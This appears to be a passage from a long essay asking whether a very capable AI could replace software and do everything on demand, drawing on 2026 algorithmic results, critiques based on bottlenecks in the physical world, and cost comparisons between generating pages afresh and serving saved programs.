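A shop that wants to know whether any three of its products cost exactly $100 together faces a version of 3SUM. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) published the faster methods for this problem and for shortest paths in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. They had earlier tried a similar approach with other formulas and failed. Anthropic's model Claude then found a formula that worked, and they simplified and strengthened it. For a million numbers, the new exponent for 3SUM saves only about 1% of the steps, and extra work within each step could cancel that saving.

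Claude's method solves a problem about finding triangles in networks. Experts had shown that a fast solution would also give fast solutions to 3SUM and shortest paths, so they considered the problem reliably hard. Because Claude found a fast solution, the same results also give faster methods for both of those problems, and for others such as comparing the structures of RNA molecules.

Researchers had also proved lower bounds for these problems in restricted models. One proof showed that any method that learns about distances only by comparing the lengths of paths needs about n³ steps to find all the shortest paths. That proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the new method, which counts triangles instead, much as the limit on comparisons didn't apply to the shop's numbered bins.

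In 2021 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven published a method for multiplying whole numbers that takes about n log n steps. OpenAI's new method reduces the power of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 2⁻¹⁸², which would make no measurable difference for any number that people could write down. Yet Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, calls it a huge advance compared with earlier improvements. He points out that experts had expected this result to be false, whereas most of the other results OpenAI released were believed to be true.

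### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that satisfiability always takes exponential time. Clever methods might reduce the factor by which each extra switch multiplies the work, but it could never fall as close to 1 as anyone liked. Other researchers used this Exponential Time Hypothesis to derive limits for hundreds of problems. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, 2026, the hypothesis is false. Anthropic published a refutation too. In the new methods, the number of steps is 2 raised to a power that grows like

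n × log log n / √(log n)

instead of like n. For large enough n, this is smaller than any fixed fraction of n.

"Large enough" here means far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is about 2²⁶⁶. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's method tries every setting when the puzzle has fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that methods similar to Anthropic's gain nothing on the general problem below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

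A supporter of the on-demand forecast therefore can't use the refutation to show that an AI will solve a puzzle with 1,000 switches, nor could a critic have used the original hypothesis to show that it won't. The hypothesis described how quickly the hardest puzzles get harder as switches are added. Ordinary programs could already solve many practical puzzles with a million switches, because those puzzles often have a structure that makes them easier.

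Brunner and colleagues propose replacing the 1999 hypothesis with a weaker one from 1990. It allows the exponent of 2 to grow more slowly than n, but not as slowly as n^0.99 or any other fixed power of n below 1. They show that many of the limits derived from the 1999 hypothesis still follow in a slightly weaker form. The 1990 hypothesis is also unproved, and they discuss which assumptions to fall back on if it is false.

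### New limits that AI proved

Running a neural network mostly means multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method for two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had brought it down to about 2.371. The exponent can't be less than 2, because the answer has n² entries. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

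In early October 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25. Several mathematicians then found their own proofs, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) wrote out the steps. On November 24, OpenAI proved that no method can have a lower exponent, and confirmed the result with Lean, a program that checks proofs. For two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, any method needs at least 500 million multiplications or divisions, while the schoolbook method uses a trillion.

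The proof supposes that a faster method exists. That method could shrink a certain kind of network, built to test whether all the words in a list are different. Repeating this would make the network smaller than another theorem allows, so the faster method can't exist.

On the same day OpenAI settled a similar question about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound recording into its frequencies. Phones and medical scanners use the fast Fourier transform, a 1965 method that takes about n log n steps. In early October OpenAI had published a slightly better method. *Faster Fourier Transform* (Cook, 2026) describes it as faster only in a very theoretical sense. The November proof shows that about n√(log n) steps are both enough and necessary.

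This result applies to linear circuits, in which each step takes two available numbers, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, notes that a 1973 proof established n log n as the minimum only for circuits with no constant larger than 1. For a million measurements, log₂ n is about 20 and its square root is about 4.5, so the saving is at most a factor of four or five. Real programs would probably save less, because they spend much of their time moving data, which the circuit model leaves out.

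These two proofs count against the idea that a superintelligence would find a faster way to do everything. No AI will ever multiply every pair of n × n matrices in about n^2.2 arithmetic steps. But an AI might still find that it doesn't need the whole product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams's method calculates only selected entries in the product of two long, thin matrices, and takes fewer steps than the full product has entries.

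### Weaknesses in internet cryptography

Hardness assumptions also protect the connection between the woman's browser and the shop. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, in both cases while testing models it had not yet released. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, so they were there from the start.

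The companies reported the findings to the US government and say they are not an immediate threat to the public. They also say the findings do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies had planned to move their systems to these standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

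The companies do not name the affected algorithms or give the cost of an attack, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. An outsider can't tell from the statement whether a thief would need a laptop or a data centre, or whether a particular shop is at risk.

The post-quantum standards also rest on unproved assumptions. Even a proof that P and NP differ would not prove the standards secure, because it would show only that some cases of a problem are hard, and a cipher needs almost every key to be hard to find.

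Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that one kind of cipher is secure against any intelligence. It uses a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Without the key, a thief can't rule out any message of that length. But the shop would have to get a new key to each customer secretly before every exchange, so it uses ciphers whose security depends on unproved assumptions.

Proving that one part of a system is secure doesn't make the rest secure. No AI can work out the woman's random session token from her behaviour, but a thief who could break the encrypted connection could read the token as her browser sent it.

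To judge an objection to the on-demand forecast, we therefore need to know whether it relies on a proof or an assumption. An assumption can be disproved, as several were in 2026, although supporters of the forecast can't count on any particular one being disproved. A proof holds for every intelligence, but only for the exact task and permitted steps it covers. For example, if a critic says that an AI could never sort a shop's products in fewer than 8,530 steps, the proof covers this claim only if the AI has to compare the products in pairs.

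### When an approximate answer is enough

Supporters can also reply that people seldom need a perfect answer. If the delivery company has 10,000 addresses, finding the shortest round may take too long, but existing programs can usually find one only a few per cent longer, which would delay the driver less than traffic does. Proofs about exact answers don't count against an AI that only has to do this well.

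But good approximations can also be hard to find. In the switch puzzle, setting every switch by a coin toss satisfies seven-eighths of the rules on average, because a rule fails only when all three of its switches land the wrong way (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8). Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, if P and NP differ, no method in P can guarantee to satisfy any fixed share above seven-eighths, even when some setting satisfies every rule. OpenAI's lower bound for the Fourier transform also holds when the circuit is allowed to make certain kinds of error.

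For some requests, an approximate answer is useless. With a good cipher, a key with 255 of its 256 bits right produces gibberish, with no sign that the guess was close. The woman's total must also be exact, since a 1% error would make it $89.10 or $90.90 instead of $90. But calculating the total takes a single addition, and most of the other calculations in her visit are just as easy. The main exception is the calculation a thief would need to break the encryption, and the shop depends on nobody finding a fast way to do it.

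## What does an AI need besides intelligence?

Even if an AI did every calculation in the woman's visit instantly, somebody or something would still have to take her new shoes off the warehouse shelf and carry them to her door. Besides thinking, most projects need equipment, materials, time and other people's agreement, and a very clever AI could be short of any of these. Supporters and critics of the on-demand forecast disagree about how much such shortages would slow a superintelligence down and whether it could find ways round them.

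Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, made the best-known version of this criticism in *Thinkism* (2008). "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that anyone smart enough can solve a problem just by thinking about it. He quotes a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out within hours how proteins fold and emails orders to laboratories that make them. Two days later it receives the parts for a tiny machine that can build better machines. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that nobody can discover how cells age by reading existing papers, because the papers don't contain enough data. New experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up the cells. He also argues that without a collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about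 particles.

The protein example has since given both sides some support. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold quickly predicted the shapes of many proteins, where a laboratory might need months or years for one. But it could replace so many new experiments only because it had learned from about 170,000 shapes that experimenters had worked out and published over roughly five decades. Kelly never denied that AI would speed up science, only that the results would be instant.

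### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thinks it would be wrong to expect this AI to transform the world in days, and just as wrong to expect it to add very little.

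Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it has run out of planes, hiring another pilot achieves little. Economists would say the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei suggests judging intelligence the same way, by asking how much being smarter would help with a task and how soon. He lists five things that could hold back a very intelligent AI.

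| Limit | Amodei's example | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals develop at their own pace | The delivery van takes time to arrive |
| Need for data | Physicists lack the measurements to choose between theories | Nobody has measured the woman's feet |
| Intrinsic complexity | Nobody can predict three orbiting bodies far ahead in general | Demand for boots depends on next winter's weather |
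| Constraints from humans | The law requires clinical trials | The woman has to agree to the payment |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Moving the shoes takes energy |

Amodei treats only physical laws as absolute limits. Given time, an AI might invent laboratory tests that replace animal experiments, or help build a bigger particle accelerator or improve the system of clinical trials. He therefore expects the other limits to slow progress without stopping it, and guesses that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

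His main reason is that a few discoveries drive most of the progress in biology, and the same people often make several of them. This suggests to him that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. His example is CRISPR, a bacterial defence system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

But biologists spent some of that delay waiting for data. They first noticed the unusual repeated DNA in 1987. In 2005 they reported that pieces of it matched viral DNA, a match they could find only because other researchers had sequenced those viruses. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from viruses. A cleverer reader of the existing papers could have saved some of the 25 years, but probably not all of them.

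### When thinking takes no time

A simple model shows how much the other inputs matter. Suppose that a share *a* of a project's time goes on thinking and the rest on waiting for the physical world. If the thinking becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the same reasoning about parallel computers in 1967. If a project is 90% thinking and 10% waiting, infinitely fast thinking makes it 1/0.1 = 10 times faster. The maximum speedup is 2 times if the project is half waiting, and 100 times if it is 1% waiting.

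Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 days. Reading, planning and analysis take 90 of them, and the other ten are spent on five tests, run one after another, in which cells grow for two days each. If an AI did the reading, planning and analysis instantly, the project would still take ten days. This assumes that the waiting stays the same, but an AI could also redesign the project to shorten it.

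| Change | Days needed | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 |
| Thinking is 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 |
| Thinking takes no time | 10 | 10 |
| Thinking takes no time, and better planning cuts the five tests to two | 4 | 25 |
| Thinking takes no time, and all five tests run at once | 2 | 50 |

Thinking 100 times faster instead of 10 times faster saves about eight days, but going from there to infinite speed saves less than one more. After that, the AI gains much more by changing the tests. It could choose tests that each teach it more, and it could plan for every possible result in advance so that no test has to wait for another. Either way, it still has to wait two days for the cells to grow. To go faster, it would need a different kind of test, perhaps using bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, but it couldn't answer every question about human cells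 by testing bacteria.

Amodei is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in biology in one year, yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, which is at least as fast on average. Under this model, both guesses can be right if the limit is on how quickly each project can finish, not on how many can run at once. Given enough laboratories, millions of AIs could run thousands of projects side by side, but few would finish in the first year.

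Better ideas can also shorten the wait. Amodei says clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each of two groups, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation (how much results typically vary between patients). An effect of 0.1 requires 1,600 patients per group, while an effect of 0.5 requires 64. An AI that invented a drug five times as effective could therefore test it on 1/25 as many people.

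Some waiting would still be necessary. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within this period, but acknowledges that we might not know it had succeeded. We could only prove that a treatment lets people live to 150 by waiting for someone to reach that age.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on bottlenecks

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet wrote an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI rapidly improves itself until it far exceeds human ability. He sees a brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, tools, other people and their culture. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes his claim that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck". In a later interview on the AI Podcast, *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agreed that systems can improve themselves, but said that improving one part makes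 another part the bottleneck. He gave the example of science, where the number of people has grown rapidly but, in his view, the pace of important discoveries has not increased much.

Chollet had complained that believers in an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. Yudkowsky responded in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute he co-founded. He wrote that a human would look this way to a chimpanzee, and that the technology of 2017 could have seemed like magic in 1517. People then would not have recognised an air conditioner's design as a way to cool a house, because they didn't know how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. A superintelligence might similarly get round an obstacle by using a law of nature that nobody has discovered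 yet.

But the comparison with 1517 also supports Chollet's argument, because people then had essentially the same brains as people in 2017. The difference came from five centuries of experiments, instruments and books. The chimpanzee is a better example for Yudkowsky's argument. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, with their baby son for nine months. Gua never learned to talk, so a human environment isn't enough without a suitable brain.

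An AI can learn much of what those five centuries produced from books and papers, but it can't learn the result of an experiment that nobody has done. This was also titotal's objection to the idea of inferring gravity from a video.

Yudkowsky also mentioned how fast machines had improved at the board game Go. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and within three days was beating the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It could play 4.9 million games against itself because a computer can simulate Go perfectly, so in terms of Amdahl's law there was almost no waiting. A simulated cell, however, can be only as accurate as biologists' knowledge of cells, and Kelly points out that researchers have to check it against real cells, which grow at their usual speed.

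Supporters also expect an AI to get better physical help. In an online discussion of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant suggested that an AI could run experiments at least ten times faster with humanlike robots than with people. This is plausible for preparing samples and taking measurements, though not for growing cells. Another participant asked how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of Amodei's bottlenecks. Nobody can be, so we shouldn't treat today's waiting times as permanent, but we also can't assume that every bottleneck has a shortcut.

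### Capability and power

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish an AI's capability, or what it can do, from its power to change its surroundings. They attribute human power to knowledge and tools, because modern people can alter the planet's climate with much the same brains as their Stone Age ancestors had.

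Patel (2026) writes in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means being able to achieve goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Legg and Hutter's formula mostly avoids this problem because it measures performance across a huge range of environments, and Stalin would have a secret police in few of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. Companies have to turn a new ability into a product, people have to start using it, and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, after they had rearranged their factories around production lines.

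Testing also causes delays. Cotra and Narayanan give the example of self-driving cars in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* Developers have to wait for the cars to make mistakes on real roads before they can learn from them, and the public may not want to be part of the experiment.

theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, objects that nobody has explained why an AI could not learn any given human task, including managing other AIs. Developers could pay people to record themselves doing a job and train an AI on the recordings, and investors are putting large sums into robots for physical work. If this is right, AI could also do much of the slow work of adapting, such as redesigning the factory and filling in the permit applications.

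This is a strong objection to Kapoor and Narayanan's belief that people using AI will keep up with AI alone in most fields. They already accept that a chess player with a computer can hardly do better than follow the computer's advice. The objection is weaker against their claim that change takes time, because an AI manager would still have to wait for permits and building work.

Kapoor and Narayanan also made two testable predictions. They expect AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has held so far, since the AI systems at Metaculus had only matched the best human team by summer 2026. Persuasion matters because an AI without hands may need people to act for it, but it will seldom have to persuade them to act against their interests. In the scenario Kelly quotes,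 for example, the AI orders its proteins from laboratories that sell them.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) said that self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence, because an AI can't remove outside bottlenecks by improving its own design. That position has since moved a little. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the normal-technology framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improving AI.

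In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) treat bottlenecks as only the starting point. If clinical trials are holding up new medicines, they ask how to make the trials faster. Amodei asks much the same question, and his essay lists five bottlenecks. It is therefore unfair of them to use his prediction about a century of progress to illustrate a view that often ignores bottlenecks.

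Bottlenecks offer less protection against criminals. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan that AI will affect jobs slowly, but he worries more than they do about its dangers. In their reply to him, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. For example, a thief could use AI to attack a shop without anyone's approval, even while the shop spends a year testing an AI checkout.

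### Waiting for approval in Utah

A pilot program in Utah shows how human constraints can slow an AI down and then loosen. On October 5, 2026, an AI from the company Nolla Health began issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

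The AI can't skip these stages by being cleverer, because they exist to give other people evidence about it. Suppose the AI treats its first 500 patients without a serious mistake. By a standard statistical rule, the state could then be 95% confident that its rate of serious mistakes is below 3/500, or 0.6%. Even a perfect AI would have to treat about 30,000 patients to show, with the same confidence, that its rate is below one in 10,000.

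Doctors could test the AI on thousands of old cases much faster, but that would mainly show whether it agrees with earlier doctors. To learn how its own patients respond, they have to wait to see whether the treatments work, which usually takes weeks for acne. Approval can still speed up as evidence builds. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

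### Waiting for electricity and chips

An AI also needs physical inputs, including electricity, to run at all. The International Energy Agency expects the world's data centres to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). That is the output of about 114 large nuclear reactors running all year. AI facilities account for roughly three-quarters of the increase.

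The agency says grid connection delays are holding back growth, as are shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging (the step that joins chips together and connects them to the rest of the machine). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can now supply, and companies will not build them all. For now, these AI companies lack enough power and equipment to make full use of their expertise.

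This is a limit on today's machines, not on intelligence in general. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows capable minds that use little power. A more capable AI might design more efficient chips or write programs that need fewer chips. New programs could help almost immediately because they run on existing machines, but new chips would take longer because they have to be manufactured, and building a new factory takes years.

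### Getting the shoes to the door

Suppose the woman spends five minutes in the online shop and the shoes arrive two days later. Her visit takes up less than 0.2% of the total time. If an AI read her wishes and completed the purchase instantly, she would get the shoes five minutes sooner.

The shop would gain more by redesigning the delivery. In 2013 Amazon patented a way of sending goods towards customers before they order. An AI that predicted the woman would buy the shoes could have a pair waiting at a depot near her home, which might cut the delivery to a few hours. But if only 40% of similar customers buy, the other 60% of the pairs will have to be sold to someone else nearby or sent back to the warehouse.

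The shop also has only three pairs in her size. If four customers order them today, one will have to wait, even if an AI runs the shop perfectly. The AI could order another pair from the factory, which would need materials, machines and time to make it. The AI can't be sure that the shoes will fit, either. It could estimate her size from a scan of her feet, but she would have to agree to the scan, and she might still find the shoes uncomfortable after an hour's walk.

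Direct generation avoids most of these problems when the product is information, such as a picture or a page. Karpathy's example suited the forecast well because the AI only had to supply pictures of the dishes, and the restaurant still cooked the food.

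## Would a very capable AI still write and keep programs?

Even when the product is only information, an AI that could generate it afresh for every request might have good reasons not to. Most accountants can add up a column of figures by hand, but they use a spreadsheet. Supporters of the on-demand forecast therefore have to show both that an AI could do without software and that this would work better than writing a program once and keeping it.

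A program records decisions so that they can be reused. The people who wrote an online shop's checkout program decided how to add up a basket, when to charge for delivery and what to do if a card fails, and the shop has reused those decisions for every customer since. An AI that handled purchases without a program would have to make those decisions again each time.

### The break-even point

Let C be the cost of making a program and keeping it in working order, N the number of times people use it, and r the cost of each run. Let g be the cost of generating the same result afresh. Keeping the program is cheaper when

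C/N + r < g

or, as long as g is larger than r, when N is greater than C/(g − r).

Current prices show how far apart g and r are for the page with the red shoes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the price of the company's most capable generally available model for technical work as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million tokens written. Suppose the model reads 5,000 tokens of instructions and product facts, then writes 10,000 tokens of page code, or about 40 kilobytes:

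g = 5,000 × $8/1,000,000 + 10,000 × $40/1,000,000 = $0.44

Any reasoning the model did before writing would add to this.

The shop could instead save the code and send out copies through CloudFront, Amazon's service for delivering web pages. AWS's *Amazon CloudFront pay-as-you-go pricing* lists US charges, after a free allowance, of $0.01 per 10,000 secure requests and $0.085 per gigabyte. A small program that inserts the current price costs another $0.10 per million runs, and looking up that price in a stored table costs $0.03 per million reads. For one copy of the page, this comes to

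r = $0.000001 + $0.0000034 + $0.0000001 + $0.00000003 ≈ $0.0000045

Generating the page therefore costs about 100,000 times as much as serving a saved one. The shop would pay for photographs and its main database either way.

If each visitor looks at ten pages and one visitor in 50 buys something, the shop has to generate 500 pages for each $80 sale. At 44 cents a page, that would cost $220. Serving 500 saved pages would cost about a fifth of a cent.

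How soon a program repays its cost depends mostly on who has to check it.

| What the shop keeps | C | g | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first page the AI generates | $0.44 | $0.44 | 2 |
| A page program that the AI writes and tests | $10 | $0.44 | 23 |
| The same program, after $1,990 of checking by people | $2,000 | $0.44 | 4,546 |
| The checked program, if model prices fall a hundredfold | $1,990.10 | $0.0044 | About 453,000 |

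Checking AI-written code is still a large part of the work. *Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) tested AI coding tools that built working web applications in two to 21 minutes. The code contained mistakes, so developers had to inspect it and ask for corrections several times. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls this work a "verification tax". It cites an analysis of 6,000 coding sessions in which users kept only 44% of the code AI agents produced.

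The last row of the table favours direct generation only because it includes the cost of human checking for the program but not for the fresh pages, and that cost doesn't fall when models get cheaper. If a person had to approve each page, approving a single program would cost far less. If nobody had to check anything, the cost of the program would fall with model prices, from $10 to 10 cents, and the program would still pay for itself after 23 visits.

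The shop can also generate only the part that needs to differ. It could keep the page's code and have the model write each visitor a new headline. If the model read 500 tokens and wrote 50, each headline would cost about $0.006.

### How small errors add up

Cost is only one reason to keep a program. If an AI gets each step of a process right with probability p, and errors in different steps are independent, the chance that it completes n steps without an error is pⁿ. For an AI that is right 99.9% of the time,

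0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

An AI with a 1-in-1,000 chance of error at each step would complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. To do so 99% of the time, it could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

A more capable AI would presumably make fewer errors and could correct some of those it made. If it fixed nine out of ten, the success rate for 1,000 steps would rise from 37% to about 90%. It could also do each step twice and compare the answers, although this helps less if it tends to make the same mistake both times. The calculation therefore shows a serious problem for today's models but doesn't prove that a superintelligence would be unreliable.

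Ordinary programs contain errors too, but they usually repeat the same error under the same conditions. A checkout program that adds $80 and $10 correctly today will normally do so tomorrow. If it mishandles a discount code, it will do so for every customer who enters the code, which could be worse than an occasional slip. But once a programmer fixes the fault, it is fixed for every customer. For some programs, a proof checker such as Lean can even confirm that the result will be right for every possible input.

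We can therefore learn about all of a saved program's future runs by testing it, but if an AI works out each purchase afresh, testing only lets us estimate how often it goes wrong. If reliability mattered, an AI would have a reason to write the program, test it thoroughly and then use it.

### Why the same input should give the same output

Some organisations need consistency even when several answers would be reasonable. Suppose a bank lends $10,000 at 6% a year for 90 days. If it counts a year as 365 days, the interest is $147.95. If it counts 360 days, as some lenders do, the interest is $150. Both methods are reasonable, but the bank has to use the one it agreed with the customer, and an auditor who repeats the calculation has to get the same figure. A more intelligent AI would still need to know what the bank had agreed to choose the right method.

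A court may need to know how a company reached a decision months earlier. If the woman sued the shop in June for refusing a refund in March, the shop could run its March program on her March order and show which rule applied. An AI that had made the decision without a fixed rule could write a convincing explanation in June, but the explanation might have nothing to do with how it decided in March.

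Other programs also depend on consistency. The shop's accounting program might read each order's total from a field labelled "total". If the AI relabelled the field "amount due" one morning, a person would understand, but the accounting program might record no sales that day.

Supporters can reply that developers can make a model repeatable by removing or fixing the randomness it normally uses in picking each token. But an unimportant change in the request, such as an added greeting, could still change the answer, and so could a new version of the model. To get March's answers in June, the shop would have to keep March's model, which is itself a very large program.

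People who maintain software also need a record of changes. Programmers group related changes, add a short description and save the group as a "commit", which they can later reverse (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*). If the checkout starts overcharging customers on Thursday, the shop's programmers can look at Wednesday's commits and undo the one that caused the error.

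### What a completely neural computer would need

Some of the strongest supporters of direct generation accept these requirements. *Neural Computers*, a paper by researchers at Meta and KAUST, proposes that a single neural network do the work of the whole computer, and it sets four conditions for a "completely neural computer".

| Condition | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Turing complete | It can carry out any computation if it has enough memory | It can follow discount rules of any length |
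| Universally programmable | Inputs can install routines that it can use again later | The owner explains the refund rule once |
| Behaviour-consistent | Its behaviour changes only when someone explicitly reprograms it | Serving 1,000 customers leaves the refund rule unchanged |
| Advantages of its own | It does some things better than an ordinary computer, and people can program it in new ways | The owner demonstrates how to wrap a gift order instead of writing instructions |

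A network with a fixed, finite memory can't meet the first condition, which requires memory that can grow without limit. The second requires more than answering requests well. If the owner had to explain the refund rule to the machine every morning, the machine would not count as programmed.

To meet the third condition, the researchers separate running from updating. Running means using an installed ability without silently changing the machine's later behaviour. Any change to that behaviour is an update, which someone has to make openly through a programming interface. Suppose a customer types, "From now on, refunds are available for 90 days." The machine should treat this as an ordinary message, so the 30-day rule stays in force for the next customer. If the owner makes the same change as an update, it should apply to everyone.

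This separation requires clear rules about what the machine remembers between tasks and what counts as reprogramming it. It also requires evidence that people can replay and compare, and a way to return to an earlier version. The researchers suggest that gates, parts of a network that control when its memory can change, might help. Their prototypes still have trouble reusing routines and controlling updates. The researchers expect the long-term solution to need a fundamentally new neural network design.

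Even if such a machine met all four conditions, it would still keep programs. An installed refund routine lets it work out the steps once and reuse them, whether it stores them as lines of code or as numbers in a network. The researchers write that "code becomes one installation medium among several", alongside written instructions, examples and demonstrations. Their proposal would remove the separate app, which is a large part of what the forecast promises, but not the need for stored procedures.

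### More capable AI has written more software

So far, improvements in AI have led to much more code. Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing that the Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarises in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). In the third quarter, code contributed per engineer per day was more than 45 times the 2024 average.

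The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts the second-quarter figure at only eight times the 2024 level. The two figures may not count the same code, so the increase between them is hard to interpret. Neither measures how much more useful work the engineers did, since an AI can write 1,000 lines where a careful programmer would write 100.

Other companies also use AI for much of their programming. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites reports that AI produces 75% of Google's new code and close to 30% of Microsoft's codebase. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, people and AI agents made a billion commits in 2025. By April 2026 they were making 275 million a week, according to GitHub's chief operating officer (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 14 billion.

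Much less of this work reaches the public. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing those who had started using AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits by 180%. The number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases rose by only 30%. The researchers think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide when to release it. Amdahl's law describes the same kind of limit.

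Even so, developers released about 600,000 new apps on Apple's App Store in 2025 and about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, according to estimates reported in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026). But downloads increased by only 2% while new releases doubled, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026).

Demirer and colleagues similarly found that the share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may have trouble finding the good ones, and the data can't separate these explanations.

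These figures support the view that AI leads to more software rather than replacing it. When programs become cheaper to write, people write some that were not worth the expense before. But the figures come from a period when generating a result from scratch was still slow and expensive for many tasks. A supporter of the forecast could fairly argue that the growth in software will end once AI can do this quickly and cheaply.

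### Programs for one or two people

App stores also miss programs that people make for themselves. In the blog post *What Even Is An OS Now?*, Ptacek (2026) describes a Mac full of programs created by asking an AI in English, and predicts that many applications, perhaps most, will have only one or two users. One might forecast the weather for a single Chicago neighbourhood, because the nearest weather stations miss the effect of the lake. Another might tell a driver which of three roads to take home, without showing a map.

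Suppose an AI can write the weather program for $2, or work out each morning's forecast without it for 5 cents. If running the program costs almost nothing, it repays its cost in about 40 mornings. A program can therefore be worth keeping for one person who uses it regularly.

Ptacek expects "the entire concept of prefabricated fixed-function applications" to fade. He predicts that strangers will supply building blocks instead of finished apps, although large projects such as browsers and word processors will remain. In the same post, he announces a company that will build a phone for this purpose and acknowledges his commercial interest.

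Like the on-demand forecast, this prediction is that people will stop choosing from a catalogue of finished apps. The two differ on purpose-built software, because a program that does one job for one person is about as purpose-built as software can be. The Mac's owner also keeps the programs in its menu bar from one day to the next.

### The case for generating afresh

Supporters reasonably reply that the break-even formula counts only costs and assumes the two results are equally good. A page made for one visitor might sell more shoes than a page made for everyone. If model prices fell a thousandfold, the 500 pages generated per sale would cost 22 cents in total. A shop that makes $20 on each pair would then profit from the tailored pages if they raised sales by a little over 1%. Saved pages would still be cheaper to serve, but the difference would matter little to the shop.

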